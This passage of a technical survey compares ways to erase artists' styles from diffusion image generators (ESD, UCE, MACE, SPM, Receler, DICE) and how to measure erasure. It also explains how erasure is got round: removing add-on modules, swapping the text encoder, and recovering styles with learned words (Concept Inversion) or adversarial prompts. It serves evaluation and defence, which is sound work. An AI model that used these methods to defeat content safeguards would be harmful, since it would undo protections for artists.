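| Stable Diffusion 1.4, nothing erased | 29.63 | 28.90 | 14.04 |
| MACE | 22.59 | 28.58 | 12.71 |
| UCE | 21.31 | 25.70 | 77.72 |
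| ESD-x | 20.89 | 21.21 | 15.19 |
| Concept Ablation | 29.26 | 28.54 | 14.08 |

ESD-x lowered the retained artists' scores almost as much as the erased artists' scores, so it no longer erases selectively at this scale. Concept Ablation erased almost nothing. UCE's FID of 77.72 is far above the 15.09 its developers measured at 100 styles, probably because their preserve list protected 900 artists, while Lu and colleagues had only 100 to retain.

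MACE is clearly the most selective method when erasing 100 styles, but the evidence suggests it is not when erasing only one. On UnlearnCanvas, Lee and colleagues found the target style missing from only 54.7% of MACE's images, although the classifier still recognised 89.9% of the other styles. MACE seems to leave much of the target style intact because it emphasises protecting everything else.

### Modules that sit beside the weights

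In MACE, LoRA serves to erase. Only the training goal determines whether an adapter removes a style or restores one.

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-Dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, reduced the adapter to the smallest possible size. Their module, SPM, changes the output of a layer with weights $W$ and input $x$ to

$$y = Wx + (v_{\text{reg}}^T x)\, v_{\text{sig}}$$

The vector $v_{\text{reg}}$ measures how strongly the input matches the target, and this measure scales the correction $v_{\text{sig}}$. This is equivalent to a LoRA of rank 1. Raising the rank, up to 8, made no consistent difference in erasing Mickey Mouse. An SPM adds about 0.05% to the size of the model.

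SPM trains on ESD's loss, with the empty prompt as the default anchor, plus a second loss that protects other concepts. For the second loss, Lyu and colleagues sample points in the space of text embeddings instead of writing a list of prompts. They sample points far from the target more often than close ones, and penalise any change in the model's prediction at those points. At generation time, SPM sets the module's strength for each prompt to the larger of two numbers: the CLIP similarity between the prompt and the target, and the share of the target's tokens that the prompt contains. A long prompt ending "in the style of Van Gogh" may have a similarity of only 0.46, but the module runs at full strength because the prompt contains the whole name. A prompt that describes the brushwork but leaves out the name would get a weaker correction.

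SPM does little damage to other styles. When Lyu and colleagues erased Van Gogh, the CLIP score for Van Gogh prompts fell from 74.01 to 51.80, about the same as with ESD (50.64). Picasso's score stayed at 68.96, against 70.16 in the base model and 63.48 after ESD. But the safeguards that protect other concepts lower the measured erasure of the target. In the Mickey Mouse test, CLIP judged 78.9% of images to be closer to the neutral anchor than to Mickey without the safeguards, and only 13.5% with them. Lyu and colleagues respond that the character is gone either way and that the score mostly reflects changes elsewhere, such as in the background. That may be true, but someone using SPM should look at the images and not rely on the score.

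*Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) puts a small "eraser" after each cross-attention layer and adds its output to that layer's output. The erasers together have 0.37% as many parameters as the U-Net. They train on ESD's loss plus a penalty for changing parts of the image where the target is absent.

Receler is designed to keep a concept erased even when the prompt paraphrases it. Huang and colleagues point out that after a method like UCE erases "car", the model may still draw a jeep, because the edit targets words rather than the things they describe. Receler therefore alternates between two training steps. It first holds the erasers fixed and searches for extra prompt vectors that bring the target back, by matching the frozen base model's prediction for the target. It then fixes those vectors and trains the erasers to defeat them. The vectors don't have to correspond to real words,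 so they are a harsher test than a list of synonyms. STEREO, a later method, also searches for adversarial prompts before a final round of fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues test Receler on objects and explicit content. Styles have fewer exact synonyms than objects, but users can describe them at length, so the approach should help with styles too.

The text encoder is a third place to erase a style. Lee and colleagues train only the first block of CLIP's text encoder, so that the final block's output for "Van Gogh" moves to its output for "painting". On UnlearnCanvas, this removed the target style in 96.2% of images and kept 92.7% of the other styles recognisable, a better balance than UCE, ESD or MACE achieved. The method uses 1.6 GB of memory, and the edited encoder also works in other models that use CLIP.

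### When the module can be removed

SPM and Receler leave the original weights unchanged, so anyone who has the files can delete the added module, or skip the line of code that calls it, and get the base model back exactly. This takes no paintings, training or GPU. The edited text encoder has a similar weakness, because a user can replace it with the ordinary, public CLIP encoder.

A separate module is convenient on a hosted service, where users can't remove it. The operator can add one when an artist complains, combine it with others and carry it over to a new version of the model. Lyu and colleagues trained SPMs on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and attached them without retraining to version 1.5 and to popular community models. When the weights are published, however, a separate module gives an artist little protection because users can remove it, just as they could switch off the safety filter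 in the first Stable Diffusion.

A developer could merge an SPM into the weights before release by adding $v_{\text{sig}} v_{\text{reg}}^T$ to $W$ and publishing only the sum. The module's strength would then no longer depend on the prompt, which would probably do more damage to other styles. The developer would also have to keep the module secret, since anyone with a copy could subtract it. That conflicts with Lyu and colleagues' idea of a shared library of reusable modules. UCE and MACE avoid this problem by building the erasure into the released matrices, so undoing it takes either a copy of the old weights or further training.

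### Flow-matching transformers such as FLUX

FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 have no separate cross-attention layers. Their transformers put text and image tokens into one sequence and let them all attend to one another, so the layers lack the pair of text-only matrices that was convenient to edit. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that UCE works on any architecture with linear cross-attention projections, whereas MACE relies on the denoising schedule of diffusion models and can't be applied to image generators that work token by token. In FLUX, the closest equivalent of UCE edits the layers through which the text first enters the transformer.

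EraseAnything adds an attention penalty to the ESD loss. The penalty is the sum of the columns for the target's words in the joint sequence's attention map. Training reduces that sum, so image tokens attend less to the artist's name. A developer has to merge the resulting LoRA adapter before publishing the weights, for the same reason as with SPM.

A method designed for FLUX doesn't always erase more than older methods adapted to it. In *Haste Makes Waste?*, Ziv and Sharif (2026) erased explicit content from FLUX Dev, tuning the older methods' settings for the new architecture. A detector flagged 25.6% of images before erasure, 21.1% after UCE, 8.2% after EraseAnything and 5.7% after ESD. This ranking may not hold for styles, but UCE's small effect suggests that editing FLUX only where text enters the model is not enough.

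### Few-step models

Many recent generators need only one to four denoising steps instead of the usual 28 to 50. Developers make them by distillation, training a fast "student" model to reproduce the results of a slow "teacher". Ziv and Sharif found that ESD, UCE and EraseAnything all left more of the erased content in the students than in their teachers. For ESD, the flagged share was 8.2% in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 15.0% in its distilled version, Turbo.

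Heavily distilled models are more sensitive to small weight changes, which makes it harder to change one concept without disturbing others. A small random change to the weights altered the predictions of FLUX Schnell, a fast model, more than four times as much as those of FLUX Dev, and Turbo was over twice as sensitive as Large.

Distillation also distorts the change in the model's prediction caused by the target's name, which ESD relies on. Fast models usually have classifier-free guidance built into their weights, so the prediction with a prompt is already exaggerated. Ziv and Sharif compared this change in fast and slow models using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The similarity was 0.30 between Turbo and Large and only 0.07 between Schnell and FLUX Dev, which they used as a stand-in because Schnell's real teacher is undisclosed. The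 distortion was worst in very noisy images. ESD normally trains on images that the model has partly denoised, and for a one-step model these are always pure noise.

DICE keeps the ESD loss and EraseAnything's attention penalty but changes what the model trains on. It generates a finished image of the target with the frozen fast model and mixes in a random amount of noise, so that training covers all noise levels evenly. To protect other abilities, it penalises departures from the frozen fast model's predictions, because the usual training target would pull the weights away from their distilled values. In an ablation on Turbo, restoring the usual target raised the flagged share from 3.2% to 12.5%.

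DICE trains a rank-256 LoRA for 100 steps, which takes about five minutes on one H100 GPU. On FLUX Schnell, it cut the share of flagged images from 23.5% to 4.6%, compared with 16.1% for the best earlier method. The tests covered only explicit content and violence, so DICE's success rate for styles is unknown. Built-in guidance exaggerates the effect of any prompt, so erased styles probably survive in fast models too.

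A developer who has the slow teacher can also train an erasing LoRA on it and load that LoRA into the student. Ziv and Sharif did this with EraseAnything's LoRA. It worked better than erasing directly in the student, though not as well as erasure in the teacher itself. The two models must share an architecture.

### Choosing a method

ESD-x is a sensible first choice for erasing one style from a Stable Diffusion model with public weights. UCE with several hundred preserved artists is a quick alternative worth testing beside it. MACE becomes attractive when there are dozens of artists to erase. SPM suits a hosted service that must add and remove styles often.

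Lyu and colleagues estimated the table's times for ESD, Concept Ablation and SPM, which are in A100 GPU-hours and include data preparation. The last column shows how many concepts each method handled at once in tests by its developers or others.

| Method | Weights changed | Data needed | Time per concept | Concepts handled together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | Cross-attention | Target's name | 0.7 GPU-hours | Best with one; at 100 styles it damages the others as much |
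| Concept Ablation | Cross-attention | Anchor prompts and about 1,000 generated images | 0.4 GPU-hours | Four styles; almost no removal at 100 |
| UCE | $W_K$ and $W_V$ | Names to erase, an anchor and a long preserve list | Under a minute for the whole edit | About 100, with 900 preserved |
| MACE | $W_K$ and $W_V$, with merged LoRAs | Eight generated images per concept, with masks | 50 training steps, plus merging | 100 |
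| SPM | None; adds a rank-1 adapter | Target's name | 1.2 GPU-hours, reusable on related models | 20 |
| Receler | None; adds erasers after cross-attention | Target's name | Alternating rounds of training | One object, or several kinds of harmful content |
| Text-encoder editing (Lee and colleagues) | First block of the CLIP text encoder | Prompts naming the target, and an anchor | 30 passes over the prompts for a style | One in the main tests; several in an additional test |
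| EraseAnything | LoRA on the transformer | Target's name and unrelated concepts to keep | LoRA training | One |
| DICE | LoRA on joint attention | Target prompt; the model generates the images | About five minutes on an H100 | One |

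## Measuring how much of a style is in the images

Researchers have several ways to count how often an erased style still appears, and the counts can differ widely. In *To Generate or Not?*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023) ran 50 Van Gogh prompts through a model from which Concept Ablation had erased the style. The style still appeared in 12% of the images by one count and in 52% by another.

### Comparing an image with a text

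CLIP converts an image and a text into two vectors of equal length. The CLIP score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{CLIP score}(x, p) = \frac{f(x)\cdot g(p)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(p)\rVert}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the vector for image $x$ and $g(p)$ is the vector for text $p$. Some papers multiply the result by 100, so they report 0.35 as 35.

Scores for a style fall in a narrow range. In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, a study of what happens to erased models under further training, Stable Diffusion 1.4 averages 0.35 on 20 Van Gogh prompts and an ESD-u model averages 0.28. Sometimes the score barely changes. In *Unlearning or Concealment?*, Sen Sharma, Sarkar and colleagues (2024) measured 21.83 for the prompt "Starry Night by Van Gogh" before erasure with ESD and 22.02 after.

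The captions that CLIP trained on mostly name what a picture shows. Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, used CLIP to find the closest match to generated pictures in a large collection. CLIP tended to match a painting of a dog with another picture of a dog, whatever its style. So if an erased model is given the prompt "olive trees in the style of Van Gogh" and generates olive trees without his style, the image still matches most of the prompt.

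*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) instead uses CLIP as a classifier, comparing the image with several candidate texts and counting only the best match. This is a better test, because the olive trees raise every candidate's score about equally.

### Style classifiers

The usual classifier for artists' styles comes from Zhang, Jia and colleagues. They fine-tuned a vision transformer, an image-recognition network, on a collection of real paintings called WikiArt to sort images into 129 classes. *Concept Score Relearning* (Tae, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still uses it, on images generated from 50 prompts each for Van Gogh and Picasso.

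The classifier ranks all 129 classes for each image. The top-1 rate is the share of images for which Van Gogh ranks first, and the top-3 rate is the share for which Van Gogh ranks among the first three. An image with a probability of 0.35 for Monet, 0.30 for Van Gogh and 0.10 for Cézanne counts toward the top-3 rate but not the top-1 rate. On the same prompts, the top-1 and top-3 rates were 12% and 52% for Concept Ablation, 2% and 16% for ESD, and 62% and 78% for UCE.

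Zhang, Jia and colleagues added the top-3 rate because the top-1 rate excluded images that looked to them like Van Gogh. But the classifier could also rank Van Gogh third for a vaguely Post-Impressionist landscape. *Image Can Bring Your Memory Back* (2025) accepts Van Gogh anywhere in the top ten. With 129 classes, random guessing would pass that test 8% of the time, compared with 2% for top-3 and 1% for top-1.

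The classifier is also less reliable on generated images than on real paintings. In *UnlearnCanvas*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a larger network on WikiArt. It named the right style for 85.4% of real test paintings, but for only 56.7% of images from a Stable Diffusion model fine-tuned on the same collection. Part of that gap is probably due to generated images that imitated the style poorly. In *Memory Self-Regeneration*, Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025) retrained an ESD model on a few images and could see Van Gogh's brushstrokes and swirling skies again, but the top-3 rate rose only from 16% to 28%. They describe their classifier as highly uncertain.

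### UnlearnCanvas

Zhang, Fan and colleagues built UnlearnCanvas to avoid this problem. They collected 20 photographs of each of 20 kinds of object, such as dogs and trees, and used the photo-editing service Fotor to convert every photograph into 60 styles. That makes 400 images per style. *GUDA* (2026) puts the total at about 24,400 images, including the original photographs.

To use the benchmark, a researcher first fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the collection, so that the model can draw all 60 styles. The researcher then erases one style, generates images and runs two classifiers on them, one for styles and one for objects. The style classifier is right about 98% of the time on images from the fine-tuned model. The benchmark has three main scores:

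- Unlearning accuracy is the share of images prompted in the erased style that the classifier does not assign to that style.
- In-domain retain accuracy is the share of images prompted in other styles that the classifier assigns correctly.
- Cross-domain retain accuracy, when the target is a style, is the share of images in which the classifier recognises the requested object.

These are the averages for style erasure:

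| Method | Unlearning accuracy | In-domain retain accuracy (other styles) | Cross-domain retain accuracy (objects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.6% | 81.0% | 94.0% |
| UCE | 98.4% | 60.2% | 47.7% |
| EraseDiff | 92.4% | 73.9% | 98.9% |
| SalUn | 86.3% | 90.4% | 95.1% |
| SPM | 60.9% | 92.4% | 84.3% |
| Concept Ablation | 60.8% | 96.0% | 92.7% |

ESD and UCE remove the style almost equally well, but after UCE the classifier fails to recognise more than half of the objects. Unlearning accuracy alone would not show this, since a model that produced only noise could score close to 100% on it.

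Many UnlearnCanvas styles are closer to photo filters than to a painter's manner. *Compositional Concepts Erasing* (2026) still uses the benchmark, and its selection includes "Winter", "Crayon", "Bricks" and "Cold Warm" alongside Van Gogh. Such styles are uniform and easy to tell apart, which makes the classifier accurate, but they are a poor stand-in for the style of Kelly McKernan, whose pictures vary and resemble those of other illustrators. The paper uses subsets of 6, 12, 15 or 25 styles, so its scores are not directly comparable with averages over all 60.

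### Embeddings made for style

A classifier can only recognise the artists in its training set, and few contemporary illustrators are in WikiArt. Somepalli and colleagues avoid this limit by training a network called CSD (Contrastive Style Descriptors) to turn any image into a vector that represents its style.

CSD starts from CLIP's weights and trains on 511,921 images with 3,840 style tags, mostly names of artists, media and movements. Training moves the vectors of two images closer together if they share a tag or are altered copies of the same image. The copies are flipped, rotated or resized, which leaves the style intact. Somepalli and colleagues left out the blurred and recoloured copies that image-recognition networks usually train on, because those teach a network to ignore brushwork and colour.

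To score a model on an artist, they average the vectors of the artist's paintings into a prototype and compare generated images with it:

$$\text{style similarity} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} f(x_j)\cdot \bar f_a, \qquad \bar f_a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(y_i)$$

where $y_1,\dots,y_n$ are the artist's paintings, $x_1,\dots,x_m$ are the generated images and $f$ is now CSD. They scored Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 96 artists this way, and Greg Rutkowski came out low. Only afterwards did they learn that the model's developers had reportedly left Rutkowski's work out of the training data. This is good evidence that the score can detect a missing style.

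After looking through the images, Somepalli and colleagues hypothesized that a score below 0.5 for a single image means the style is absent and that a score above 0.8 strongly indicates it is present. A partly erased style is likely to score between the two.

CSD matches styles slightly better than CLIP. For a WikiArt painting, the nearest neighbour among the other paintings was by the same artist 64.6% of the time with CSD and 59.4% with CLIP. Random choice among the 1,119 artists would succeed 0.09% of the time. Most of CSD's errors confused painters of the same movement, such as Monet with Alfred Sisley and Gustave Loiseau, or Picasso with Georges Braque. A model that can no longer imitate Monet but can still imitate Sisley could therefore score high for Monet, so it helps to also compute the similarity to a few artists with related styles.

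*DiffSim* (2024) proposes another similarity measure, which uses the features of a diffusion model without fine-tuning it.

### When the subject passes for the style

All of these measures can count subject matter as style, and test prompts often make this worse. *The Illusion of Unlearning* evaluates Van Gogh with 20 prompts, 13 of which contain the word "swirling" or "starry". Others describe sunflowers in a vase, twisting olive trees and a whirling windmill. Even if Van Gogh's name no longer had any effect on a model, it would still draw swirling stars if the prompt mentioned them. A classifier could then easily label the picture a Van Gogh, and the CLIP score would rise too.

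To measure how much the subject matters, Somepalli and colleagues generated images with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and used CSD to find the nearest real image for each. When the prompt was only "A painting in the style of" and an artist's name, the nearest image belonged to the right artist 24.5% of the time. When the prompt also asked for a dog, this fell to 4.9%. The model may be worse at applying a style to a subject that the artist rarely painted, or CSD may depend partly on the subject, and this test can't separate the two explanations.

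*TINA* (2026) reports a more extreme mix-up, in which CCE, an existing technique for recovering erased styles, mostly produced portraits of Van Gogh. Their CLIP score against the words "Van Gogh" would probably be high even if they didn't have his style.

It helps to include subjects that the artist never painted, such as a laptop or a motorway, and to run every prompt a second time without the artist's name. If 30% of the images for "starry seascape with crashing waves" count as Van Goghs when the prompt doesn't mention him, the same rate with his name shows nothing about the style.

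### LPIPS and FID

LPIPS and FID appear in most papers on erasure, but neither detects a particular style. LPIPS compares two images by passing both through an image-recognition network and adding up the differences between their internal features. Its designers weighted the sum to match human judgements of similarity. In erasure papers, both images normally come from the same prompt and seed, the number that fixes the starting noise. Tae and colleagues, for example, compare an erased model's images with the same model's images after an attempt to bring the concept back. A high value could come from returning brushstrokes, or only from the harmless changes in layout that probably also inflated ESD's figures. LPIPS is more useful for prompts that erasure should not affect, where a low value suggests that the images have changed little.

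FID compares two whole collections of images. A network turns every image into a vector, and the formula compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the two sets of vectors:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

FID usually compares real photographs with images that the model generated from their captions. Those captions rarely mention painters, so FID can show that an erasure damaged the model but not that a style is gone. FID also depends on the set-up. Lu and colleagues measured 14.04 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, while Polowczyk and colleagues measured 17.02 for the same model. Many erasures change FID by less than this difference, so values are comparable only within a paper.

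### Damage to neighbouring artists

EraseBench, by Amara and colleagues, focuses on concepts that are close to the target. For styles, it covers 15 artists and their neighbours. For example, after Van Gogh's style is erased, it tests the styles of Paul Cézanne and Émile Bernard. It uses more than ten prompts per concept and ten seeds per prompt, with CLIP as the classifier.

Efficacy is the share of images in which CLIP still recognises the erased artist, and generality is the same share for paraphrases of the target. Sensitivity is the share for similar artists who should survive. A harmonic mean combines the three:

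$$H = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{100-\text{efficacy}} + \dfrac{1}{100-\text{generality}} + \dfrac{1}{\text{sensitivity}}}$$

A harmonic mean is low if any one of its parts is low, so a method that damages similar artists' styles scores poorly even if it removes the target style thoroughly.

| Model | Efficacy (lower is better) | Generality (lower is better) | Sensitivity (higher is better) | Harmonic mean |
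|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing erased | 72.3 | 80.7 | 69.0 | 29.3 |
| ESD | 15.1 | 61.9 | 40.3 | 47.7 |
| UCE | 21.1 | 52.2 | 61.0 | 60.0 |
| MACE | 20.2 | 36.7 | 49.2 | 61.7 |
| Receler | 8.7 | 45.3 | 22.8 | 41.0 |
| AdvUnlearn | 14.5 | 37.4 | 27.4 | 47.8 |

AdvUnlearn trains the text encoder against adversarial prompts. Like Receler, it removes the target style well but badly damages the styles of similar artists. In one of the benchmark's examples, erasing Edgar Degas's style visibly changed pictures in the style of Mary Cassatt.

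UCE preserved similar artists best in EraseBench but was far behind ESD at preserving other styles in UnlearnCanvas. The two benchmarks use different base models, styles and classifiers, and UCE also depends heavily on its preserve list. A ranking from one benchmark is therefore weak evidence about which method will do the least damage to artists similar to a particular erased artist.

Amara and colleagues also tried to prevent the damage by setting the erasure method to preserve similar concepts. With objects this helped somewhat, but the erased concept began to reappear as the list of similar concepts grew. A developer who adds concepts to a preserve list should therefore measure the erased concept again.

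### Human judges

People can notice things that classifiers miss, but untrained people are not especially good at recognising styles. Somepalli and colleagues showed 30 people a picture and four others, one of them by the same artist. The participants were worse at identifying that one than most of the networks compared, including CSD.

Image quality is easier to judge than how much of a style an image contains. Amara and colleagues asked 11 people to compare 50 pairs of images of concepts that erasure should have left alone. Each pair had one image from the base model and one from an erased model. The participants generally preferred the base model's images and saw fewer distortions in them. Amara and colleagues did not use their automatic quality scorer for artists' styles because its developers had not trained it to judge art.

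Asking people to compare an image with several real works by the artist, as Gandikota and colleagues did in 2023, is still a sensible way to measure style. The artist or someone who knows the work well would be a better judge than a random volunteer.

### Scoring an attempt to recover the style

The attack success rate is the share of test prompts for which an erased model produces the target after someone tries to bring it back. Zhang, Jia and colleagues split it into the part that needed no attempt and the part that the attempt added:

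$$\text{ASR} = \text{ASR}_{\text{pre}} + \text{ASR}_{\text{post}}$$

If an erased model still produces Van Gogh's style for 8 of 50 prompts and an attack recovers it for 30 more, the total is 76%, but 16 of those points were present before the attack. Reporting only the total can make a failed erasure look like a successful attack. UCE's top-3 rate was 78% before any attack, so an attack could add at most 22 points.

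The Knowledge Recovery Score of Polowczyk and colleagues measures how much of the lost performance comes back:

$$\text{KRS} = \frac{\text{recovered} - \text{erased}}{\text{base} - \text{erased}}$$

The three values are classifier rates for the same prompts. If a classifier finds the style in 90% of the base model's images, 10% of the erased model's and 58% after retraining, the score is (58 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.60, which means retraining restored 60% of what erasure had removed.

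The score can also be 0.60 when the erasure hardly worked. Suppose the style remained in 85% of images after erasure and retraining raised this to 88%. The change is only three percentage points, which could easily be chance, so the Knowledge Recovery Score should be reported with the three rates. Classifier errors also affect the score. For the ESD model whose Van Gogh style visibly returned, with a base rate of 100%, the score works out at only 0.14.

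*The Illusion of Unlearning* measures how long an erasure lasts by fine-tuning an erased model on ten related concepts in turn, such as Fauvism and Cubism when the target is Van Gogh. The revival point is the number of concepts after which the target counts as revived, meaning that the average CLIP score is within 0.02 of the base model's and a classifier finds the target in at least 30% of images.

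For Van Gogh, the base model has a CLIP score of 0.35 and an accuracy of 0.98, so the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.30. After four concepts, the ESD-u model reached 0.33 and 0.29. It missed the accuracy threshold by one of the 100 test images, so its revival point is 5 rather than 4. A revival point of 0 means that the style passed both thresholds before any training, so the erasure had failed.

The two thresholds also require different amounts of recovery. The ESD-u model started with a CLIP score of 0.28 and an accuracy of 0.08. It had to regain 71% of what it had lost to reach a CLIP score of 0.33, but only 24% to reach an accuracy of 0.30. This can produce odd results. In a test on the actor Angelina Jolie, one erased model's accuracy rose to 0.61, twice the threshold, but the model still counted as resistant because its CLIP score stayed too low.

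Both numbers are judgment calls that the data don't settle. The researchers call 0.02 a conservative choice, but an artist might reasonably object that a style isn't gone if it appears in 29% of images. Choosing between top-3 and top-10, or between 0.5 and 0.8 for CSD, also takes judgment. Publishing the scores at every checkpoint lets readers apply their own thresholds.

### Concept retrieval and confidence scores

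Sen Sharma and colleagues start the image with the base model and let the erased model finish it. If the erased model continues in the target style, they conclude that the concept was hidden rather than removed. They then train a classifier to tell the base model's images from the erased model's, and apply it to the $N$ finished images $p_i$. The concept confidence score has two versions:

$$\text{CCS}_{\text{retain}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i P(\text{base} \mid p_i), \qquad \text{CCS}_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big(1 - P(\text{base} \mid p_i)\big)$$

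The concept retrieval score uses the cosine similarity between the classifier's features for $p_i$ and for reference images, either $o_i$ from the base model or $u_i$ from the erased one:

$$\text{CRS}_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\big(\cos(f(p_i), f(u_i))\big)$$

$$\text{CRS}_{\text{retain}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Big(1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\big(\cos(f(p_i), f(o_i))\big)\Big)$$

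Two of the four formulas conflict with the explanations printed beside them. Sen Sharma and colleagues write that a low $\text{CCS}_{\text{forget}}$ is a good result, but by the formula a low value means the images still look like the base model's. They also write that a high $\text{CRS}_{\text{retain}}$ means close agreement with the base model, but a perfect match gives 0.5, the lowest possible value. The scores also depend heavily on the choice of classifier. For the prompt "Starry Night by Van Gogh", $\text{CRS}_{\text{forget}}$ is 0.03 with one network and 0.30 with another. Anyone who uses the method should report the average probability and the two cosine similarities directly.

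The result also depends on how many steps the base model runs before the erased model takes over. With more steps, more of the style is already in the unfinished image, and the erased model has to supply less of it.

### A minimum set of measurements

Testing whether a style is gone requires at least a style classifier, a style-similarity score, scores for styles that should be untouched, and several seeds per prompt. The classifier should report top-1 and top-3 rates. CSD is a good choice for the similarity score, particularly for living artists who aren't in WikiArt. The untouched styles should include those closest to the erased artist's and some from unrelated painters. A single FID measurement on everyday captions is enough to catch a broken model.

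The number of seeds matters because small samples are noisy. With 50 images, a measured rate of 16% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. With 200 images, the margin falls to about 5 points, or somewhat more because images from the same prompt tend to be similar. Twenty prompts with ten seeds each would give 200 images, and repeating them without the artist's name would bring the total to 400 per model. The base model, the erased model and every retrained version should all get the same prompts and seeds.

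## Checking an erased model without retraining it

Suppose an erased model responds to "a harbour in the style of Van Gogh" with an ordinary painting of a harbour. The model may have lost the style, or it may still be able to produce it but no longer connect it with the name. Several checks help tell these cases apart without updating the model's weights. Most change the prompt, the starting noise or the network's internal values during generation. It makes sense to run them before any relearning test, and to redo the erasure if one brings the style back.

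### Plain and paraphrased prompts

The first check uses the prompts that the erasure was designed for. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) tests ten styles, including those of Rembrandt, Caravaggio and Kelly McKernan, with several prompt templates for each. GPT-5 names the style of each image. A general model like GPT-5 may recognise illustrators who aren't in WikiArt, but a tester should first check that it can identify those illustrators from their real works.

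A prompt tests the erasure only if the base model produces the style for it. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) kept only prompts and seeds that passed this check. Even among these, their stricter detector found Van Gogh's style in only 68% of the base model's images and Monet's in 47%. They also discarded about a fifth of all their candidates, which included objects and characters as well as styles, because the erased model still drew the target.

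The result of a check also depends on the sampler, the procedure that removes the noise step by step. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) tested ESD-x, ESD-u and UCE with a sampler that adds no randomness, and the target concept appeared in close to 0% of images. With two common samplers that add random noise at each step, it appeared in 13% to 21% of images. A test that uses only one sampler can therefore miss a failed erasure.

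ESD's results on EraseBench showed that paraphrases are harder to block, so the prompts should also name famous paintings and describe the brushwork. EMMA, a 2026 benchmark that Shi and colleagues describe, tests such implicit prompts and checks whether the model can still generate similar-looking concepts.

### Learning a new word for the style

No list of paraphrases covers every possible input, so Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) searched directly for an input that makes the erased model draw the style. Their technique, Concept Inversion, is described in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*. It uses textual inversion to learn a vector for one new word from six pictures of the style, with all the model's weights frozen. If the model can still draw the style, some vector should trigger it even though the artist's name doesn't.

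Pham and colleagues tested learned words on seven erasure methods from 2023, including ESD, UCE and Concept Ablation. Fifty people rated the images' similarity to real works on the five-point scale that Gandikota and colleagues had used. The average was 1.31 when the prompt used the artist's name and 3.7 when it used the learned word. For erased celebrities, the detection rate rose from 8% to 67%. The learned words also worked in the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. Pham and colleagues conclude that the seven methods act as input filters, which block certain words and leave the style in the model.

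Textual inversion was invented to teach models new things, so a concept it recovers from an erased model might be newly learned rather than left over. Pham and colleagues tested this possibility on an unmodified model with four film characters. The technique worked much worse for Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099, who hardly appear in the training data, than for Sonic and Miles Morales. It also worked worse for a handwritten digit that they had left out of a small model's training.

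These controls are less convincing for styles than for characters. A style missing from the training data may still be a mixture of colours and strokes the model can produce, and a new vector can probably describe part of that mixture. The recovered images scored higher than those the unmodified model produced from the artist's name, so some of the information seems to have come from the six pictures.

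Classifiers detect much less recovery than human raters do. In tests of TINA+, an August 2026 extension of *TINA*, Concept Inversion (there called CCE) recovered Van Gogh's style from ESD in only 8% of cases. The learned word can attach to the wrong feature of the training pictures, such as Van Gogh's face, so a tester has to look at the images. Pham and colleagues also found a few erased models that resisted Concept Inversion, but those models produced poor images for unrelated prompts too.

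### Steered away or destroyed

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues describe two ways an erasure could work. In guidance-based avoidance, the model can still draw the style, but the prompt no longer guides it there. In destruction-based removal, the model has become unlikely to produce pictures in that style, whatever the prompt. The prompt may still push the model towards the old style, but the model ends up drawing the nearest thing it still can.

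To see which account fits which method, they erased ten objects and three styles (Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol) from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and ran several probes. One used a learned word. In another, the base model ran the first 10 of 50 steps and the erased model finished the image. A third added extra noise at every step, which lets the model reach images it would not normally produce, and kept the best of 24 attempts.

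The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the erased object. The last column gives the same rate for objects the erasure should have left intact. The three methods new here are RECE, which repeats a closed-form edit like UCE's; Task Vector, which trains a copy of the model to draw more of the target and then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original; and gradient ascent, which raises the training loss on pictures of the target.

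| Method | Plain prompt | Learned word | Finishing the base model's image | Extra noise | Other objects (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
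| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

The learned word separates the two accounts best. All seven methods look alike under plain prompts, but the learned word brings the object back in 58% to 71% of images for the methods that edit only cross-attention, and in about 6% or fewer for the last three. Results from the other probes mostly agree, with exceptions such as STEREO, which resists a learned word and extra noise but often completes an image that the base model has started. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues therefore advise against relying on any single probe, and they conclude on their project page that most existing methods steer the model away from the concept.

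What the model draws in place of the erased concept is also informative. As erasure got stronger, gradient ascent and Task Vector settled on one consistent replacement, while ESD's replacements varied. A consistent replacement is a less reliable sign, because steering can also produce one. Concept Ablation, for example, trains the model to steer towards an anchor.

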